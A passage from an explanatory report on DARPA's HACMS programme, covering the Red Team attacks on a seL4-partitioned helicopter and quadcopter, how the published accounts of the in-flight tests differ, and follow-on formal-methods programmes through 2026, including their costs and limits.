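All five accounts agree on the main point, that attacks which began in an unimportant part of the system did not reach the parts that fly the aircraft. Four say the helicopter was flying during an attack. The fifth, by Fisher and colleagues, mentions the maintainer and the tampered camera in its description of the final demonstration, but does not say whether the helicopter was flying.

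Only Klein and colleagues, DARPA and the seL4 developers say that the Red Team had access inside the camera partition while the helicopter was in flight. Klein and colleagues are the most important of these sources because they worked on the project. They open their article with the two attacks of February 2017, and later say that in the same in-flight attack the Red Team had all the code and documentation, and root access to the camera's virtual machine.

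Four of the six people who wrote that article also co-wrote the paper by Cofer and colleagues, which describes prepared attacks and does not mention root access in flight. So the two papers probably don't disagree about what happened. The simplest explanation is that the Red Team used its knowledge and access to prepare the attacks, the helicopter then flew with the attacks on board, and Klein and colleagues condensed these steps in their account. Their wording would also fit a live session in which the hackers tried whatever they liked during the flight, but the article does not describe one.

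DARPA's case study gives two versions of the in-flight test on one page. Near the top, the Red Team repeats its original remote takeover attempt with the helicopter in flight. Further down, the Blue Team, which built the system, repeats the test from inside the camera partition, with two test pilots "at the controls". Klein and colleagues report one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. The case study also says the pilots remarked that the helicopter flew just as before, a remark Fisher and colleagues attribute to the safety pilot in 2015. DARPA seems to have merged the 2015 flight, the root-access test and the 2017 flights into one account. The case study adds that nobody has hacked the system since, and mentions an open contest at the DEF CON hacking convention. Air Force Magazine reports that everyone who tried there failed, but that contest involved the quadcopter, not the helicopter.

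The root-access test on the helicopter lasted six weeks, so most of it must have happened on the ground. Four attacks are well documented: an open-ended attack on the helicopter that was mostly or entirely on the ground, a full-scale attack on the quadcopter in the air, and two prepared attacks on the helicopter in the air. Three accounts suggest a free-form attack on the flying helicopter, but none gives its length or describes what the attackers tried.

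This gap matters less than it may seem for the security of the partitions, because the kernel enforces the same boundaries on the ground as in flight, and the hackers had far more time on the ground to look for holes in them. The gap matters more for timing, because no documented test had a person adjusting an attack while the helicopter was flying a mission. The Red Team's vehicle assessment reports, which hold its detailed results, would probably settle what happened.

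## Later use of the result and its limits, 2017 to 2026

Fisher writes that in the last phase of HACMS the researchers began trying the method on other vehicles, to show that its success did not depend on the quadcopter or the helicopter. DARPA lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks among the military systems that later received HACMS tools. Rockwell Collins announced on 24 April, most likely in 2017, that it had also won a DARPA contract to apply the tools in support of US Navy programmes. Shephard Media's report, *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work*, does not identify any ship or aircraft.

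In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress directed the Department of Defense to study the methods and tools of programmes such as HACMS. Fisher attributes this clause to the success of HACMS. But a study does not commit anyone to using the tools, and the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking for a strategy to move DARPA's formal methods research into production in its report on the 2026 act, as the Pentagon official Forrest Shull notes in *Provable Security* (2026).

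### CASE and PROVERS

DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to make the HACMS approach repeatable on larger systems. Engineers again started from an AADL model, and new tools derived security requirements from it. An engineer could choose, for example, to put a filter in front of a vulnerable component. The tools added the filter to the model and generated its code, along with a proof that the code met the filter's contract.

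Another tool, HAMR, turned the finished model into software. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes a proof that the code contains every connection in the model and no others. On the helicopter, Trusted Build had turned the model into software mostly without proof.

The final CASE demonstration took place in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021. It used the Common Avionics Architecture System from Collins Aerospace, formerly Rockwell Collins. The team wanted to let pilots and soldiers connect tablets to the avionics wirelessly, which gives attackers a new way in, so it sent the wireless traffic through one computer running seL4, with Linux as a guest. This gateway blocked a tablet running malicious code and filtered the tablets' messages. When someone faked the radio signal of another aircraft, the system tagged the false aircraft rather than deleting it, perhaps because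 deleting a real one by mistake would be dangerous.

The current programme, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), is meant for engineers without training in formal methods. Collins is applying it to RapidEdge, software that lets several drones plan and fly a mission together. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) reports that RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission. The test used a real processor board but simulated aircraft, and two RapidEdge applications had to run elsewhere because they did not fit on the one processor core available.

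RapidEdge is at roughly the stage the helicopter reached in Phase 1, with old software running in a virtual machine on top of the seL4 kernel. The kernel controls what enters and leaves the virtual machine, but an attacker who gets inside can still reach all the mission software there. Cofer lists a firewall, a network guard and a behaviour monitor as later additions.

### Is the design in service on any aircraft?

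No public source documents a fielded aircraft that uses the design. The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, classes both the helicopter and the quadcopter as a "Tech Demo" in *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. Its commercial examples include a voice system for air traffic controllers but no aircraft. The foundation adds that many uses are not or cannot be public.

Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel runs in unnamed national security systems and in electric cars that the Chinese manufacturer NIO launched in 2024. Shull counts more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods tools to military acquisition programmes without naming any, though some may well involve aircraft. The quadcopter's own flight software "has not seen widespread adoption", according to Amorim and colleagues, although anyone can download it.

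### "Yet to be successfully hacked"

DARPA's case study states that to this day the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". How much this means depends on how often people have tried. The published accounts describe these attempts since the rebuilding began:

| Date | Attackers | Aircraft | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around the end of 2013 | Red Team | Quadcopter | Radio only |
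| Summer 2015 | Red Team | Both | Radio, then root access to the Linux partition |
| February 2017 | Red Team | Helicopter | USB device and tampered camera software |
| End of Phase 3, 2017 | Red Team | Both | Not described in detail |
| August 2021 | Visitors to DEF CON | Quadcopter | Camera software |

One group of attackers made every known attempt on the helicopter. The last known attempt was in 2017, so the years since then add no evidence about the helicopter's security.

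On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, the hacking convention in Las Vegas. Ray Richards, the DARPA programme manager, told Air Force Magazine that this was the first time the agency had invited all comers. Visitors could do whatever they liked with the camera software, including crashing its virtual machine, which ground controllers could then restart remotely. None reached the command link. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as safety rules required.

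The quadcopter's code was open source, so anyone could have studied it beforehand. But the accounts don't record how many people tried or how long they spent, and a visitor to a convention is unlikely to match six weeks of work by a paid team. DARPA's claim is accurate if it means that nobody is known to have broken out of the camera partition of either rebuilt aircraft. Draper reported that some vulnerabilities remained in the HACMS vehicles, so the claim can't be taken to mean that the aircraft had none.

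### How the Army tells the story

In July 2024 the US Army Secretary, Christine Wormuth, flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter and afterwards asked how to stop hackers from turning such machines against their owners. DARPA's director answered by describing HACMS. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) recount this exchange in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, an Army article that urges wider use of formal methods. They argue that verified software would need fewer updates, so units could operate for longer without communications. Mills is the Army's adviser to the DARPA director, and Kapadia and Price also work with the agency.

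They overstate what the test showed. They write that HACMS "proved unequivocally" that both aircraft could be protected even when hackers had full access "for months". Each documented assessment lasted six weeks, as they say later, and the Red Team had root access to one partition. Their comparison of the result to a bank with an open front door and a locked vault is more accurate.

They also cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but don't explain how DARPA reached it. One possible basis appears in DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, which links roughly 80% of the software vulnerabilities in a large public catalogue to parsing, the step in which a program reads incoming data. Verified parsers could remove many of these. However, an attacker may need only one of those that remain,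 and on the helicopter the partitions mattered more than the number of vulnerabilities.

### The Reaper and the other joint demonstrations

The joint demonstrations that Mills and colleagues describe are part of DARPA's Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which applies the tools to equipment already in service. The Air Force chose first, picking the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in June 2025. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says each project has about 24 months and lists the Army, Navy and NASA as partners for further projects. The Army was considering an entire acquisition line instead of a single vehicle.

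The Capstone projects will measure cost, time and required expertise as well as security, which HACMS did not do systematically. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a smaller scheme, the Accelerator, will fund 18-month projects in which a red team attacks a system before and after the work. Military Embedded Systems reported that DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, declared "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" at the event where the agency announced it.

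Progress has been slower than that. In May 2026 Shull listed the Capstone projects as running from 2025 to 2028 and marked the Pentagon's strategy for wider adoption "pre-decisional". Shull's slides include no results from the Reaper.

The Reaper's future has also become less certain. The United States lost dozens of them in the war with Iran, and the Air Force now wants large numbers of a cheaper successor much sooner than planned, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). A retrofit would be worth less if the Reaper has fewer years left to fly. The lessons could still apply to the successor, since DARPA wants the Capstone to produce a guide for other programmes.

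### Attacks that need no software flaw

Amorim and colleagues study what they call stealthy attacks, in which someone who controls the ground station sends a drone commands that are authentic and correctly formed, but harmful. They discuss three examples that affect widely used drone software:

- **The parachute.** The ArduPilot autopilot will open a drone's parachute while the drone is climbing, although its documentation says it should not.
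- **The pitch limit.** PX4, another autopilot, lets the ground station raise the maximum rate at which the drone tips forward or back to 1,800 degrees per second. With two other settings high, 221 degrees per second was enough to cause a crash in earlier research.
- **Leftover waypoints.** One drone received more waypoints than the ground station had announced. It stored the surplus and later flew part of the old mission in place of the new one.

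seL4 cannot prevent any of these, because the commands travel over channels that the design permits. The researchers' solution is a monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules about the drone's state and settings. It would, for example, reject the parachute command during a climb. The monitor needs the kernel as well, since an attacker with control of the drone's operating system could otherwise send commands around it.

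The researchers tested the monitor and the seL4 isolation on ArduPilot and PX4 in simulation, not on either HACMS aircraft. The monitor detected all three attacks. Isolating the network software with seL4 raised the average message delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds on PX4 and from 3.4 to 3.8 milliseconds on ArduPilot, and the monitor added about a quarter of a millisecond to each. These delays seem tolerable, but the security test was easy because the researchers had chosen the attacks beforehand, and a monitor of this kind detects only attacks that someone has written a rule against.

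Amorim and colleagues write that HACMS did not consider such attacks. This is mostly fair, since the programme had set aside the problem of an attacker who poses as an authorised operator. But the helicopter's geofence already limited the harm even an authorised command could do.

### What separation cannot enforce

Separation alone does not ensure that each partition gets enough processor time, but a newer version of seL4 can limit how much each program uses. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for two microseconds in every ten, which leaves 80% of the processor for a critical control loop. This version is still unverified, and Heiser expects the proof in 2027. The existing proofs cover only one processor core, and work on timing channels continues.

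Anjana Rajan, a former White House official who now runs the company Atalanta, makes a broader objection in a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Rajan argues that the system as a whole may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as its proof requires. At the same meeting, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, sets a less demanding goal for security, which is to make an attack so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere. The helicopter demonstration is better evidence for Dehnel-Wild's view than against Rajan's objection, because it showed that breaking out of a partition was very hard but did not show that every combination of messages between the partitions was safe.

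Mills and colleagues raise a similar problem with AI. An attacker can corrupt the data that reaches a large neural network or exploit the network's own weaknesses. seL4 could confine the network to a partition, as it confined the helicopter's camera software, but the network's output could still be wrong. Proving the output correct would first require specifying what counts as correct, which is much harder for a network trained to recognise vehicles in a video than for a kernel that passes messages.

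### The cost of proof

Heiser estimates that the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Over a million lines of proof now exist. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a program with a specification ten times as large could take more than 1,000 person-years unless engineers could split it into independent modules.

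The helicopter's engineers avoided most of this cost by using a kernel that others had already verified and leaving much of the old software unverified. They still needed experts, as later projects do. According to Heiser, most successful deployments have involved either the kernel's creators or companies that hired several graduates of the creators' university. DARPA also lists the need for expertise, training and a larger upfront investment among the drawbacks of formal methods.

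Supporters reply that less testing later can make up for the expense. DARPA says that developmental and cyber testing for a typical upgrade to an older weapon system takes 12 to 18 months. Shull reports that a Pentagon assessment in 2025 found benefits for cost, quality and schedule in one acquisition that used formal methods, but Shull gives no figures. Shull also proposes five levels of assurance, from an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture to full proofs of correctness and security, so that a programme could start cheaply. In May 2026 DARPA asked for outside advice on a similar idea in *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026).

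seL4's proofs now cover more of what an aircraft would need. In 2026 Ryan Barry of the verification company Proofcraft announced that its engineers had extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, including the virtual processors on which guest systems run. The security theorems did not cover virtual processors when the helicopter flew. A team repeating the HACMS work on a suitable Arm chip could now have much better proofs for the partition that holds Linux.

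AI could make further proofs cheaper, and engineers would not have to trust it, because the proof checker would still catch mistakes in its proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused a specialised proof command, and still failed after several rounds of error messages. *PROMISE* (2026) tests a different method on 223 theorems from the seL4 project, using GPT-4.1 and two weaker models. These experiments probably understate what AI can do in late 2026, since much stronger models exist.

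Collins and its partners in PROVERS are building AI agents into their tools. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University, who leads work on HAMR, describes agents that write models, contracts and code for seL4-based systems, then test and verify them. People still help decide which properties the system should have, and they audit the results.

AI is also making attacks easier. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of open-source programming languages, reports that AI analysis of code produced worthless reports in early 2025 but found critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. The 2015 Red Team had six weeks and no such tools. A team with today's tools could search the helicopter's unverified code much faster, and would probably concentrate on the code that connects the partitions.
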